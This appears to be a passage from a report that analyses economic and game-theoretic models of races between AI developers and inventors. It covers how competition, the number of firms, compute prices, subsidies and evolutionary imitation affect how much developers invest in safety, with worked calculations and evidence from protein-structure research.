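When both teams are equally safe, the right-hand side equals the enmity, and the budget formula above gives the point where the two sides are equal. A comment on the post helps explain the limit of 1/2. Someone who wants to maximise the product of two things bought from one budget at constant prices should spend equally on each. A team with many rivals barely affects total performance, so at an enmity of 1 it maximises safety times its own performance, or $x(1-x)$.

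The limit on the damage disappears if any team's system can cause the disaster. At an enmity of 1, the teams choose the same shares as before, but each additional team adds another chance of failure.

### More firms sharing the same pool

In the calculation above, each new team has its own budget, but new AI firms may instead compete for the same researchers and chips. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues study this case with a model in which spending on speed raises a firm's chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, and spending on safety lowers the risk of "doom" but delays arrival. Firms in the model believe that being first is enormously valuable, and doom harms all of them, whichever firm causes it.

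They find that when the industry is split into more firms, a larger share of a fixed pool of resources goes to speed, which leaves less for safety. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. In his model of racing speed, Gan treats this kind of underinvestment in safety as a familiar mechanism and focuses on measuring it.

The budget formula gives a sense of the shift. If two firms share 100 units of resources, with $a = b = e = 1$, they put 33 into capability between them. Five firms sharing the same 100 units put in 44. Each firm's safety spending falls much further, from 33 units to 11. Whether this matters depends on what makes a system safe. If safety depends on the share of a firm's resources that goes into it, as in the formula, the probability of disaster rises only from 33% to 44%. If it takes a certain amount of work to make a system safe, and each firm has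 to do that work for itself, five small safety teams could be far worse than two larger ones. (These are original calculations.)

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm expects to gain from achieving AGI when the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms keep racing even though each expects AGI to be bad for it on balance. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the three researchers, explains that a firm would suffer from a rival's catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to be the winner (UChicago Harris, 2026, the public policy school where two of the three work).

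The fixed-budget model can produce the same pattern. Suppose a safe victory is worth 1, a rival's safe victory 0 and a disaster −1, which is equivalent to an enmity of one half, and let $a = 1$ and $b = 3$. The table shows what each firm can expect. (These are original calculations with equally funded firms, and the critical number is specific to these values.)

| Firms | Safety level | Expected value of winning | Expected value of losing |
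|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.14 | −0.43 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.00 | −0.50 |
| 4 | 0.47 | −0.06 | −0.53 |

If the outcome where nobody builds the system is worth 0, then with four firms even the winner's expected payoff is negative. Losing is worse still, so no firm gains by dropping out alone.

UChicago Harris suggests this could explain why some AI leaders call for regulation while investing billions in development. A common rule would relieve each firm of the pressure to keep up. A credible promise by a single firm can also help, since its rivals should respond by slowing down. Firms in the fixed-budget model also slow down in response to a more careful rival, because that rival is easier to beat and, unless enmity is at its maximum, losing to it is less bad.

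The critical number of firms also affects whether limiting compute makes AI development safer. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI forward in expectation, but it raises the risk of doom on one side of the critical number and lowers it on the other. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because each firm can then invest in safety as well as capability. Restricting compute could therefore increase the danger in a concentrated industry.

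### Buying compute at a price

A developer with a fixed budget has to take every chip for safety from something else. Developers can also buy more chips, and the decision then depends on what chips cost. Jensen and colleagues let each developer buy an amount $X_p$ of compute for performance and an amount $X_s$ for safety, both at a price $r$ per unit. The compute produces

$$p = B X_p^{\beta}, \qquad z = A X_s^{\alpha}\, p^{-\theta}, \qquad s = \frac{z}{1+z}.$$

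Here $z$ is the odds that the developer's system causes no disaster, so odds of 4 to 1 mean a safety level of 0.8. $A$ and $B$ measure how productive compute is in each use, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ measure how fast output grows as the developer adds compute. The parameter $\theta$ determines how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. If $\theta = 1$, doubling performance halves the safety odds unless the developer spends more on safety.

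Jensen and colleagues treat a high $\theta$ as a large safety tax. They suggest that a low or negative $\theta$ would suit a product that sells only if it is safe, such as a self-driving car. They model performance that comes from investment, but not performance that comes from how a company deploys the product. For example, letting a car drive itself in cities as well as on motorways makes it more useful without new research. They expect this second kind of performance to make safety harder to achieve.

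They chose these power-law formulas because measured neural network performance tends to grow with compute this way. They acknowledge that far less research exists on how safety grows with compute.

Each developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. Winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 0, and a disaster costs $d$. If $S$ is the probability that nobody causes a disaster, the expected payoff is

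$$U_i = q_i S - (1-S)\,d - r\,(X_{s,i} + X_{p,i}).$$

This is the version in which any developer can cause the disaster, so $S$ is the product of all their safety levels. In the other version only the winner can, so $S$ is the average of their safety levels, weighted by each developer's chance of winning, and the first term becomes $q_i s_i$. Apart from the bill for compute, the payoffs correspond to an enmity of $1/(1+d)$. (This conversion is original.)

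If $\theta = 0$, extra safety costs a developer only money. If $\theta$ is positive, each gain in performance reduces the safety a developer has already paid for, so safety and performance conflict even for a developer with unlimited money.

### When more expensive compute helps

One might expect cheap compute to make a race more dangerous, because it lets everyone go faster, or less dangerous, because it makes safety affordable. Jensen and colleagues find that both are possible. When developers are identical, a higher price of compute raises safety if and only if

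$$\theta > \frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

In their example, $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$, so the threshold is 1. Consider a developer whose system has safety odds of 4 to 1, and suppose that cheaper compute leads it to double both of its purchases. Its performance rises by 41%. The extra safety compute alone would also raise its safety odds by 41%, but the higher performance makes safety harder to achieve:

| $\theta$ | Safety odds after doubling | Safety level |
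|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.7 to 1 | 85% |
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 2.8 to 1 | 74% |

(These numbers are this report's own, calculated from the formulas above.) Cheap compute is therefore good for safety at $\theta = 0$ and bad for it at $\theta = 2$.

Developers also change how they divide their compute when the price changes, so this example is not a proof. Jensen and colleagues could not solve the equations in general, so they computed the equilibria numerically. Their program starts with a guess, finds each developer's best response to the others, and repeats until no developer's choice changes. It may never settle, though they report it works well in practice. They accepted a claim if it held at every set of parameter values they tried, and they say their claims are not strict mathematical results.

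Part of this one can be checked by hand. When two developers are identical, the ratio in which each divides its compute depends only on the safety odds it ends up with. At $\theta = \alpha/\beta$, the safety odds in turn depend only on that ratio. The price drops out, so the risk is the same however much compute costs. At $\theta = 0$, with $A = 10$ and $d = 1$, halving the price from 1 raises the probability that neither developer causes a disaster from 58% to 66%. (Both results are original.)

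The policy question therefore depends on whether $\theta$ is above the threshold for real systems, and there is little evidence on this. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which helpful and harmless language models improved at similar rates as the models grew, to support the view that cheaper compute could raise safety. But harmlessness in a chatbot is very different from preventing a catastrophe, and a system that can act on its own may become harder to control as it improves.

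Whether restricting compute makes AI safer depends on how safety scales with performance in Jensen et al.'s model, and on how many firms are racing in Bueno de Mesquita et al.'s. The two models differ in so many other ways that a regulator could not safely rely on either test alone.

### Subsidising one developer

A government could also make compute cheaper for one developer. Jensen and colleagues find that, if a disaster harms the developers ($d > 0$), a large enough subsidy to one of them can bring the probability of disaster as close to zero as the government likes. The subsidised developer is so far ahead that it no longer needs to concentrate on performance and uses its cheap compute for safety instead. They point out that this depends on the prize being fixed, because a developer that valued higher performance for its own sake would keep spending on it.

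An original hand calculation shows what appears to be another exception, which arises when either developer can cause a disaster and $\theta = 0$. If $\theta$ is positive, a developer that can no longer compete stops investing in performance, and its weak system is easy to make safe. But if $\theta = 0$, a weak system is no easier to make safe than a strong one. The losing developer still pays full price for compute, so it stops adding safety well before the risk is gone. With the same values as before, even free compute for one developer can raise the probability of a safe outcome only from 58% to about 75%. The exception disappears under the winner-only rule, because the losing system can do no harm.

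Unless $\theta$ is low, a small subsidy to one developer lowers overall safety, and safety recovers only when the subsidy makes that developer's price very low. Jensen's summary of the research, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, explains that a small advantage can be especially dangerous because a developer that is slightly behind may give up safety to try to catch up.

If only a modest subsidy is available, the best recipient depends on $\theta$. Jensen and colleagues simulate a race in which one developer gets twice as much performance from the same compute and the subsidy halves the recipient's price. When $\theta$ is high, helping the stronger developer is better than helping the weaker one, because a wider gap relieves the pressure on the leader. At still higher values, subsidising nobody is safest. When $\theta$ is low and either developer can cause a disaster, helping the weaker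 one is better, because a wider gap would push it to neglect safety. Narrowing the gap does little harm in this case, since neither developer gains much by sacrificing safety.

If two developers attach different costs $d$ to a disaster, subsidising the one that fears disaster less is safer under many parameter values. That developer reacts strongly to competition, so it cuts safety sharply if its rival receives the subsidy. The more fearful developer gives up less safety when it falls behind.

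The developer decides how to divide this kind of subsidy between safety and capability. According to Jensen's summary, changing prices alone is not an especially promising way to improve safety, and a discount for developers who pass a safety audit would probably work much better.

### When does safety spending come out of capability work?

The models so far assume that resources move freely between safety and capability. This assumption is most plausible for chips. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, quotes a registration statement in which the AI company Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" for research, model development, customers and internal use. The company also reports that demand for compute has historically exceeded what it had, and that it buys most of its compute under multi-year commitments made well in advance. A fixed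 budget therefore reasonably describes a lab's compute over a few months. Over several years, the lab can sign new contracts, so compute looks more like an input it can buy.

Even when a lab's total compute is fixed, it can expand safety work by taking compute from customer services instead of capability research. In Gan's baseline, a lab uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety and 45% to serve customers. If the regulator accepts an 11.5% loss of customer services over the period in which the lab develops its most advanced systems, the lab can raise safety to almost 15% of compute without reducing capability research. The extra safety work then doesn't delay any advance in capability.

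If the resources for safety come from capability research instead, progress slows, but less than proportionally. Gan assumes diminishing returns, so halving the share for capability research cuts the pace at any given moment to 71% of what it would otherwise be. Available compute also keeps growing, so an 18-month development period lengthens to about 22 months. The delay gives safety research more time, but it also prolongs exposure to existing models and postpones better services for customers.

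Where a lab should get the compute for extra safety depends partly on how much of its compute customers will be able to use once capability research ends. In the baseline, if they will be able to use more than 63.5%, the lab should take the compute from serving customers. Below that level, it should take some from capability research as well. The answer also depends on the share of compute that goes to research. By Gan's reading of Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of the company's spending on compute goes to uses other than paying customers. At that level, a lab loses less by taking the compute from capability research, however much customers can use later.

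These results come from an assumed scenario with one regulated lab, in which a deadline replaces its rivals. They show what a regulator should prefer, but a lab in a race might choose differently. Gan also assumes that the lab's total compute grows at the same rate however the lab divides it, and he does not measure customer services in money. A real lab that serves fewer customers earns less and may be able to buy fewer chips later. One commenter on the 2018 forum post raises a similar problem and suggests modeling the race as hundreds of rounds, with developers gaining resources in each round according to their investment in capability. Safety work that takes compute from customers today could then reduce capability later.

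It is also hard to tell from a lab's accounts where its safety compute came from. Anthropic estimated that about 6% of its research compute went to safety, but according to Gan, the estimate covers a single week and relies on best-effort labels. Some safety work also improves capability, so even accurate labels would not show how much capability the lab had given up.

Labs can move chips between safety and capability work more easily than they can move staff. The 2018 post expresses doubt that a developer can shift researchers' effort in arbitrarily small amounts, and it assumes only for the sake of argument that they are equally productive in both fields. If a safety specialist would contribute little to capability work, a lab that employs that person on safety pays a salary but loses hardly any performance. It loses much more if it reassigns one of its best capability researchers. Hiring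 more people also takes time. Jensen and colleagues modeled compute partly because developers can respond to a change in its price more easily than to a change in researchers' wages.

Some of the resources that go to safety also help capability directly. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) assumes that responsible development adds less to a company's speed than other investments do, but not that it adds nothing. The fixed-budget formula can include this. If a fraction $f$ of every unit spent on safety also counts towards capability, performance becomes $(1 - x + fx)^b$, and the share for safety becomes

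$$x = \frac{1}{1-f}\cdot\frac{a}{a + e\,b\,\frac{n-1}{n}},$$

up to a maximum of 1. With two teams, $a = b = e = 1$ and $f = 0.25$, each team raises its safety share from 67% to 89%, and the probability of disaster falls from 33% to 11%. Performance does not change, because the teams turn the whole benefit into safety. (This extension is original.) Treating all safety spending as a loss to capability can therefore exaggerate the danger considerably.

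Safety may also require resources that a company would not otherwise have spent on capability, such as extra training data. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider of a language model and several competing firms that use it in their products. In its example, the firms are travel agencies whose chatbots may give customers unqualified legal advice. The provider and the agencies can each pay for more safety data, which makes such accidents rarer. The extra data does not make the model less useful, because the target already includes the best balance between safety and usefulness, and the data only brings the model closer to that target.

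Competition then encourages safety, the opposite of its effect in a race. An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and can take business from its rivals, so the agencies generally invest more in safety than would maximise their combined profits. The provider may invest too little, because the fees it negotiates with the agencies do not give it the full value of a safer model. Tsoy's analysis covers everyday failures but not catastrophic risks. The firms in his model pay for their own accidents, whereas most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people who are neither their customers nor their shareholders.

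## What had economists learned about trading quality for speed?

Economists built models of races between inventors long before anyone applied them to AI. In the patent races of Loury (1979), Lee and Wilde (1980), and Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), several firms look for the same invention and only the first to find it profits. A firm can improve its odds by spending more on research, but it can't choose the invention's quality, because there is only one invention to find. Later models let a firm or a scientist decide how good the work should be before releasing it.

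### Buying a chance of discovery

In a patent race, a firm's research spending determines its hazard rate $h$, the probability per unit of time that the firm makes the discovery if it has not already done so. A firm with a hazard rate of 0.3 per year has about a 3% chance of success in the next tenth of a year. The rate stays the same however long the firm has been looking, so the probability that it has not made the discovery after $t$ years is $\exp(-ht)$.

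For firm A to win at time $t$, both firms must have failed until then, which has probability $\exp(-(h_A+h_B)t)$, and A must succeed in the next instant $dt$, which has probability $h_A\,dt$. Adding up over all possible times gives A's chance of being first:

$$q_A = \int_0^\infty h_A \exp(-(h_A+h_B)t)\,dt = \frac{h_A}{h_A+h_B}.$$

Suppose A's hazard rate is 0.3 per year and B's is 0.2. The combined rate is 0.5, so the first discovery takes two years on average, and A has a 60% chance of making it. If B spends more and raises its rate to 0.3, the odds become even and the average wait falls to 20 months.

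This is the share rule that Jensen and colleagues use, with hazard rates in place of performance. The rule therefore makes most sense for a race in which breakthroughs arrive at random and better performance makes them more frequent. But Hill and Stein (2025) point out in *Race to the Bottom* that in models of such races, past spending has no effect on the current chance of success, so firms never learn anything that would change their plans. An AI developer's earlier systems, by contrast, usually help it build the next one.

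Whether more rivals make each firm spend more depends on when the firms pay. Loury's firms pay for their research at the start, while Lee and Wilde's pay for as long as the race lasts. Suppose the prize is worth 1 and a hazard rate of $h$ costs $h^2$, either once or per year, and ignore discounting. If firms pay at the start, going from two firms to five lowers each firm's hazard rate from 0.35 to 0.28, because each is less likely to get its money back. If they pay as they go, the rate rises from 0.33 to 0.44. Extra rivals end the race sooner, so a firm does not have to keep up a high rate of spending for as long. (These are original calculations.)

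### When a firm falls far behind

Firms in a real race can often see how their rivals are doing. Harris and Vickers modeled such races in 1985 and 1987, and Fudenberg and Koh associate their models with laggards becoming discouraged. A firm that falls far behind may give up because catching up would cost more than its small chance of winning is worth.

A simple original example shows how this works. Suppose firms A and B are racing for a patent worth 1. Each pays 0.5 per year while it stays in the race and makes breakthroughs at an average rate of one per year. If both need one more breakthrough, each has an even chance of winning and the race lasts six months on average, so each expects to gain 0.25. Now suppose A needs one breakthrough and B needs two. B wins only if it makes the next two breakthroughs, which has probability 1/4. The race would last nine months on average, costing B 0.375.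 B expects to lose 0.125, so it quits, and A can finish without a rival.

This is encouraging for AI safety, since a leader without a rival has less reason to hurry. But B quits only because catching up is expensive, and a laggard that can cut safety may gamble on staying in. Suppose B could double its rate of breakthroughs for the same money by skipping tests, and A didn't respond in kind. B's chance of winning would rise to 4/9, and its expected costs would fall to 0.28. It would then stay in the race even if skipping the tests meant a 37% chance that its product would be worthless. B's calculation would leave out any harm that a failure did to other people.

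### Development time and product quality

A company can shorten a project by spending more on it or by accepting a worse result. F. M. Scherer's 1967 article *Research and Development Resource Allocation under Rivalry* is about the first option. Finishing sooner costs more, for example because the firm has to try several approaches at once instead of waiting to see whether the first one works. The firm shortens its schedule until saving more time would cost more than it brings in. If $C(T)$ is the cost of finishing in $T$ years, this happens when

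$$-C'(T) = \pi + R,$$

where $\pi$ is the profit from an extra year of sales and $R$ is the extra profit from being a year further ahead of a rival. With $C(T) = 8/T$ and $\pi = 2$, a firm without rivals takes two years and spends 4. If a rival makes each year of lead worth another 6, the firm takes one year and spends 8. (The formula is a simplification of Scherer's reasoning, and the numbers are original.) The product is just as good in both cases, so rivalry wastes money but doesn't lower quality.

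In *New Product Development* (1996), Cohen, Eliashberg and Ho let quality vary. A firm that develops its product for longer gets a better product but has less time to sell it. Suppose the product improves at speed $v$ for $T$ years, the market closes after $Y$ years, and the firm's share of sales depends on how its product compares with a rival product of quality $p_R$. In a simplified version of their trade-off, the firm chooses $T$ to maximise

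$$(Y - T)\cdot\frac{vT}{vT + p_R}.$$

With $Y = 8$, $v = 1$ and $p_R = 1$, the firm develops the product for two years and reaches a quality of 2. If development becomes twice as fast, the firm could reach the same quality in one year, but it takes 1.56 years and reaches a quality of 3.1. (The formula and the numbers are original.) Cohen and colleagues found that faster development always leads to a better product but not necessarily to an earlier launch.

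The firm in this example slows down if its rival's product is better, because customers compare the two products and a poor one loses sales. If $p_R$ rises to 2, the firm takes about two and a half years. As with Tsoy's travel agencies, competition here encourages quality, but only if customers notice the difference and care about it.

### Publishing before a rival does

Scientists face a version of this problem in which publishing second can make their work nearly worthless. In 1856, Charles Darwin was torn between writing a complete account of his theory of evolution and quickly publishing a short one. Two years later he received a paper by Alfred Russel Wallace with much the same idea, and settled for a shorter account.

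*Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2017) models two researchers who have breakthroughs in private and decide how long to let an idea mature before publishing it. Neither knows whether the other has already had the idea. In the simplest version, each has breakthroughs at a hazard rate $h$. An idea that has matured for time $w$ is worth $V(w)$ to the researcher who publishes first, and the other gets nothing.

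Suppose a researcher is ready to publish but considers waiting for another short time $dt$. If nobody else publishes, the idea gains $V'(w)\,dt$ in value. The rival publishes during that time with probability $h\,dt$, and then the researcher loses everything, $V(w)$. The researcher should therefore wait until the two are equal:

$$V'(w) = h\,V(w), \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{V'(w)}{V(w)} = h.$$

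Researchers publish when the growth rate of their idea's value falls to the rate at which their rival makes breakthroughs. A researcher with no rival would wait until the value stopped growing.

The difference can be very large. A 2013 draft by Bobtcheff and colleagues gives an example in which publishing costs a fixed amount, the payoff from the idea grows by 5% a year, and researchers discount the future at 10% a year. A researcher without a rival lets the idea mature for 13.86 years. Against a rival who takes one year on average to have a breakthrough, the wait falls to 0.93 years. A much slower rival, who takes ten years on average, would still cut it to 5.8 years. (The last figure is an original calculation from their formula.)

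When researchers become more skilled, their work can get better or worse, depending on which skill improves. If they get better at having ideas, $h$ rises and they publish sooner, so the work is less mature. If they get better at developing ideas, $V$ grows faster at every stage, so they wait longer and the work improves. A similar distinction may matter for AI, where a tool that speeds up breakthroughs could shorten testing, while one that makes each month of testing more useful could lengthen it.

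Two further results resemble those of the AI race models. A researcher who has breakthroughs more often than their rival lets ideas mature for longer, just as the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model takes more care than the team behind it. If breakthroughs become more frequent as a field develops, later ideas get less time to mature than earlier ones, and that time approaches zero if the frequency grows without limit.

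The pressure also depends on what the loser gets. Suppose, in an extension original to this report, that a researcher who loses the race publishes at once and keeps half the idea's value. Waiting then puts only half the value at risk, and the delay in the one-year example rises from 0.93 to 1.7 years. Real scientific races are closer to this case than to winner-takes-all. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) found that teams beaten to a discovery were only 2.6% less likely to publish, though their work received less attention than the winners'.

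### Evidence from protein structures

It is hard to test whether competition lowers quality, because in most fields nobody can measure the quality of a piece of work separately from its importance. Structural biology is an exception. Scientists who work out a protein's three-dimensional shape deposit it in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive with scores for how detailed the experimental data are and how well the proposed shape fits them. The archive's dates also show roughly how long each team worked on the structure after collecting its data.

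Hill and Stein used these records to study 20,434 structures, each the first for its protein. They expected the most important proteins to attract the most competitors, so that rushing would lower the quality of their structures the most. To measure a protein's importance before anyone had solved its structure, they predicted how often other scientists would cite the work, using facts such as the protein's organism and the number of earlier papers about it. They called this prediction the protein's potential, and compared structures at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th.

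High-potential structures were 3.8 percentage points more likely to involve a race between two teams, from a base of about 6%. Ordinary laboratories also finished these structures about two and a half months sooner, and the structures' quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

Important proteins might be harder to solve, which would also lower the quality of their structures. Adjusting for protein size, which predicts difficulty well, reduced the gap in quality by only about a tenth. For a stronger test, Hill and Stein examined structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams that aim to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures, compared with more than four-fifths for other laboratories, so they have less reason to care about being first. If difficulty were the whole explanation, the quality of their structures should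 fall as much on important proteins as it does in other laboratories.

It fell much less, and these groups spent more time on important proteins, not less. On low-potential proteins, where there was little competition, the two kinds of team produced work of similar quality. Subtracting the pattern in the structural-genomics groups from the pattern in ordinary laboratories leaves an estimate of the effect of competition:

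| Comparison | Time to completion | Quality (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| High against low potential, ordinary laboratories | About 2.5 months shorter | 0.7 lower |
| The same, minus the pattern in structural-genomics groups | Over 4 months shorter | 0.4 lower |
| Human against other proteins, ordinary laboratories | About 2 months shorter | 0.2 lower |

Hill and Stein consider the 0.4 conservative, because the structural-genomics groups may feel some competition too.

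In the most direct comparison, structures that ended in a recorded race were hardly worse than the rest. Hill and Stein explain that scientists respond to the threat of a rival, which a recorded race measures poorly. They therefore based another estimate, shown in the last row of the table, on human proteins, which are more likely to attract competition because of their medical value. That estimate is valid only if competition is the only reason the structures of human proteins differ in quality from others. Human proteins are not larger than other proteins, but they could be harder to work with for other reasons, so the comparison with structural-genomics groups is more convincing.

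Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with scientists in several fields, randomly varying how much competition a hypothetical project faced. Those who expected more competition said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks. This supports the causal explanation, although what scientists say they would do may differ from what they actually do.

### When nobody can repair the damage

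About 35% of the ordinary laboratories' structures in the sample were not detailed enough for designing drugs, by a standard Hill and Stein take from earlier work. But other teams eventually recovered most of the lost quality by solving the same proteins again, so rushing in this field mainly wasted money. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

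An AI disaster might leave no chance to redo the work, and it would also harm the developer's rivals. Fudenberg and Koh note that research in the earlier models of innovation races does not create a shared risk of disaster.

The following original calculation uses the researcher's dilemma to show what difference this makes. Two firms have breakthroughs at a rate of one per year, and a system tested for $w$ years works with probability $s = 1 - \exp(-w)$. Neither firm discounts the future. Testing for longer raises $s$ at the rate $1 - s$, but the rival may release its system first, in which case the firm loses the difference between the value of winning and the value of losing.

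In an ordinary market, if the first product fails, the other firm can take as long as it needs and win the market with a product that works. Losing is therefore worth $1 - s$. If a failure is instead a disaster for both firms, losing is worth $s(1-e)$, where $e$ is enmity. The firms stop testing when

$$\text{ordinary market: } 1 - s = s - (1 - s), \qquad \text{shared disaster: } 1 - s = es.$$

In the ordinary market, firms stop testing at $s = 2/3$, so a third of first products fail, and customers then get a working one from the second firm. Firms that face a shared disaster also stop testing at $s = 2/3$ when enmity is 0.5, but a third of their races end in disaster. At an enmity of 1, half of the races do.

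The two cases also differ in what the firms could gain from an agreement. In the ordinary market, one of them always gets the prize, so their combined payoff is 1 however long they test, and agreeing to test longer would bring no joint benefit. With a shared disaster and an enmity of 0.5, their combined payoff is $1.5s$, so both would be better off if they could trust each other to test longer.

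## What happens when safety slows development down?

Safety work can slow a team throughout development, for example because every experiment needs a review. A team can also work at full speed and then hold back the finished system for testing. These two kinds of delay affect the odds of winning differently, even when they add the same number of months on average.

### A lower speed or a fixed delay

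Take two equal teams whose breakthroughs arrive at a constant hazard rate $h$, as in the economists' patent races. Team B releases its system as soon as it has a breakthrough, while team A first tests its system for a time $D$. If A's breakthrough comes at time $t$, A wins only if B still has nothing at time $t + D$, which has probability $\exp(-h(t+D))$. Adding up over all possible times gives

$$q_A = \int_0^\infty h\,e^{-ht}\,e^{-h(t+D)}\,dt = \tfrac12\,e^{-hD}.$$

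If a breakthrough takes two years on average, then $h = 1/24$ per month, and six months of testing lower A's chance of winning from 50% to 39%. (This and the other calculations under this heading are original.)

Now suppose A skips the test but all its work takes 25% longer. Its average time to a breakthrough rises from 24 months to 30, so it again loses six months on average, but its chance of winning is $1/(1 + 1.25)$, or 44%. The slowdown hurts A's chances less than the test, which adds six months however early the breakthrough comes. A slowdown adds little time to an early breakthrough, and early breakthroughs are the ones that win races.

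| Average time to a breakthrough at full speed | A's chance with a six-month test | A's chance if everything takes 25% longer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 45% | 44% |
| 2 years | 39% | 44% |
| 1 year | 30% | 44% |
| 6 months | 18% | 44% |

A test of fixed length therefore cuts a team's chance of winning by a larger fraction as the field speeds up, while the effect of a proportional slowdown stays the same. Having more rivals also increases the fraction lost to a fixed test. If A is the only one of $n$ equal teams that tests, its chance of winning is $\frac1n \exp(-(n-1)hD)$. In a race of five teams that each take two years on average to reach a breakthrough, the six-month test cuts A's chance from 20% to 7%, whereas taking 25% longer cuts it only to 17%.

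A constant hazard rate means that no team is ever ahead. If the teams instead have a predictable amount of work left, a leader can pause for any test shorter than its lead and still finish first, however long the race is. Working more slowly, however, shrinks the lead every month. A leader with 12 months of work left against a rival's 18 could take 25% longer and still finish first. With 36 months left against 42, the same slowdown would make it take 45 months and lose.

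### Safe and unsafe teams

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts; preprint 2019, journal version 2020) models a race in which safety slows teams down. As in the market described earlier, safe teams move at speed 1 and pay for safety, while unsafe teams move at a speed $v$ above 1. Whoever finishes first also collects a large prize, and teams that finish together split it. A team that always ignores safety has a probability $r$ of losing all its earnings, and a team that ignores safety half of the time runs half that risk.

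The four researchers use evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread through a population when its members copy the successful ones. This means they don't have to assume that teams calculate their best choice. In their model, 100 teams meet in pairs, each with a fixed strategy. A team occasionally compares its earnings with another's, and the better the other has done, the more likely the team is to copy its strategy. Now and then a team tries a different strategy at random. When a large population contains two strategies, the one that would earn more if half the teams used each is more likely to take over.

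In a short race with a large prize, the market and the safety cost hardly matter. In the main example, a race of 100 rounds has a prize worth 100 per round, against a market worth 4. Leaving out the small amounts and measuring payoffs in units of the prize per round at safe speed gives this table:

| Own choice | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | $1/2$ | $0$ |
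| Unsafe | $(1-r)\,v$ | $(1-r)\,v/2$ |

The factor $v$ appears because an unsafe team finishes sooner and so earns more per round. Two safe teams do better than two unsafe ones if

$$\frac12 > (1-r)\frac{v}{2}, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad r > 1 - \frac1v.$$

Safety spreads if a safe team does better on average when half of its rivals are safe:

$$\frac12 + 0 > (1-r)\left(v + \frac v2\right), \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad r > 1 - \frac{1}{3v}.$$

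Both boundaries, 33% and 78% with $v = 1.5$, match those in the paper. Between them, the teams would earn more if all of them were safe, but imitation leads them to be unsafe. Han and his co-authors call this range the dilemma zone and think regulation of a short race is necessary there. Above 78%, the danger makes teams careful without regulation. Below 33%, the teams earn more from careless development than from careful development, so Han and his co-authors argue that regulation would do harm.

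Imitation is a more demanding test than the usual definition of equilibrium. Two safe teams are in equilibrium if neither gains by becoming unsafe, which requires $1/2 \geq (1-r)v$, or $r \geq 1 - 1/(2v)$. (The middle column below and the choice of speeds are original.)

| Unsafe speed $v$ | Safety is better for the teams above | Two safe teams are in equilibrium above | Safety spreads above |
|---|---|---|---|
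| 1.1 | 9% | 55% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 67% | 78% |
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 83% |
| 3 | 67% | 83% | 89% |

At $v = 1.5$ and a risk of 70%, a safe team facing another safe team has no reason to change. Safety still fails to spread, because a safe team gets nothing when it meets an unsafe one. Two unsafe teams are also in equilibrium at any risk below 100%, so two teams that start out unsafe could stay that way even at a risk of 90%.

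Safety spreads only when the risk is very high, even if cutting corners saves little time, because the slightest advantage in speed wins the whole prize. The exact speed matters only because the model counts earnings per round, as if a team that finished early could go straight on to another race. If the prize can be won only once and finishing early has no other value, $v$ drops out of both conditions. Safety is then better for the teams at any risk above zero, and it spreads when the risk is above 67%. This variation is original to this report. It leaves no range of risk in which carelessness is good for everyone, so the model's conclusion that such a range exists fits a series of commercial products better than a single race for AI supremacy.

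More teams widen the dilemma zone. With $N$ teams, the lower boundary stays at $1 - 1/v$, while the upper one becomes

$$1 - \frac{1}{N H_N v}, \qquad H_N = 1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1N.$$

With five teams and $v = 1.5$, safety spreads only if the risk exceeds 94%. A larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe team, which takes the prize from all the safe ones.

The outcome also depends on which teams compete with each other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, placed the same game on networks. Arranging the teams on a grid, where each competes with four neighbours, made almost no difference, but unsafe development became much less common when a few teams had many connections and most had few. They suggest that regulators could influence a whole industry through a small number of well-connected companies.

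### When only the careless team suffers

The risk in this game is private, so "better for the teams" refers only to the teams' own average earnings. When $v = 1.5$ and the risk is 30%, teams earn more on average by developing carelessly. It would be absurd to call that outcome better if the disaster killed bystanders. A private risk also gives each team a direct reason to be careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, people who played a version of this game chose unsafe development less often when the private risk was highest.

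The supplement to *To regulate or not* examines what happens when a careless team's disaster also destroys some or all of a safe rival's earnings. In a short race, this moves neither boundary, because a safe team that has lost to an unsafe one has almost no earnings left to destroy. The supplement does not cover the case where two careless teams can ruin each other, so the following extension is original to this report. If either team's disaster ruined both teams, and the two disasters were independent, the payoff for two unsafe teams would fall to $(1-r)^2 v/2$. With $v = 1.5$, safety would then be better for the teams at any risk above 18% but would spread only above 71%. Sharing the risk in this way lowers both boundaries and widens the gap between them.

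### Long races

If the finish is very far away, the prize adds almost nothing to a round's earnings, so teams' choices depend on what they earn from the market. Suppose the market is worth 4 per round, safety costs 1 per round, and unsafe teams move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. Before accounting for risk, two safe teams earn 1 each per round and two unsafe teams earn 2 each. When a safe team meets an unsafe one, the safe team earns 0.6 and the unsafe team earns 2.4. *Humans Are More Diverse* used the same four payoffs in its experiment. By the paper's formulas, safety is better for the teams if the risk exceeds 50%, and always-safe teams take over from unsafe ones if it exceeds 64%.

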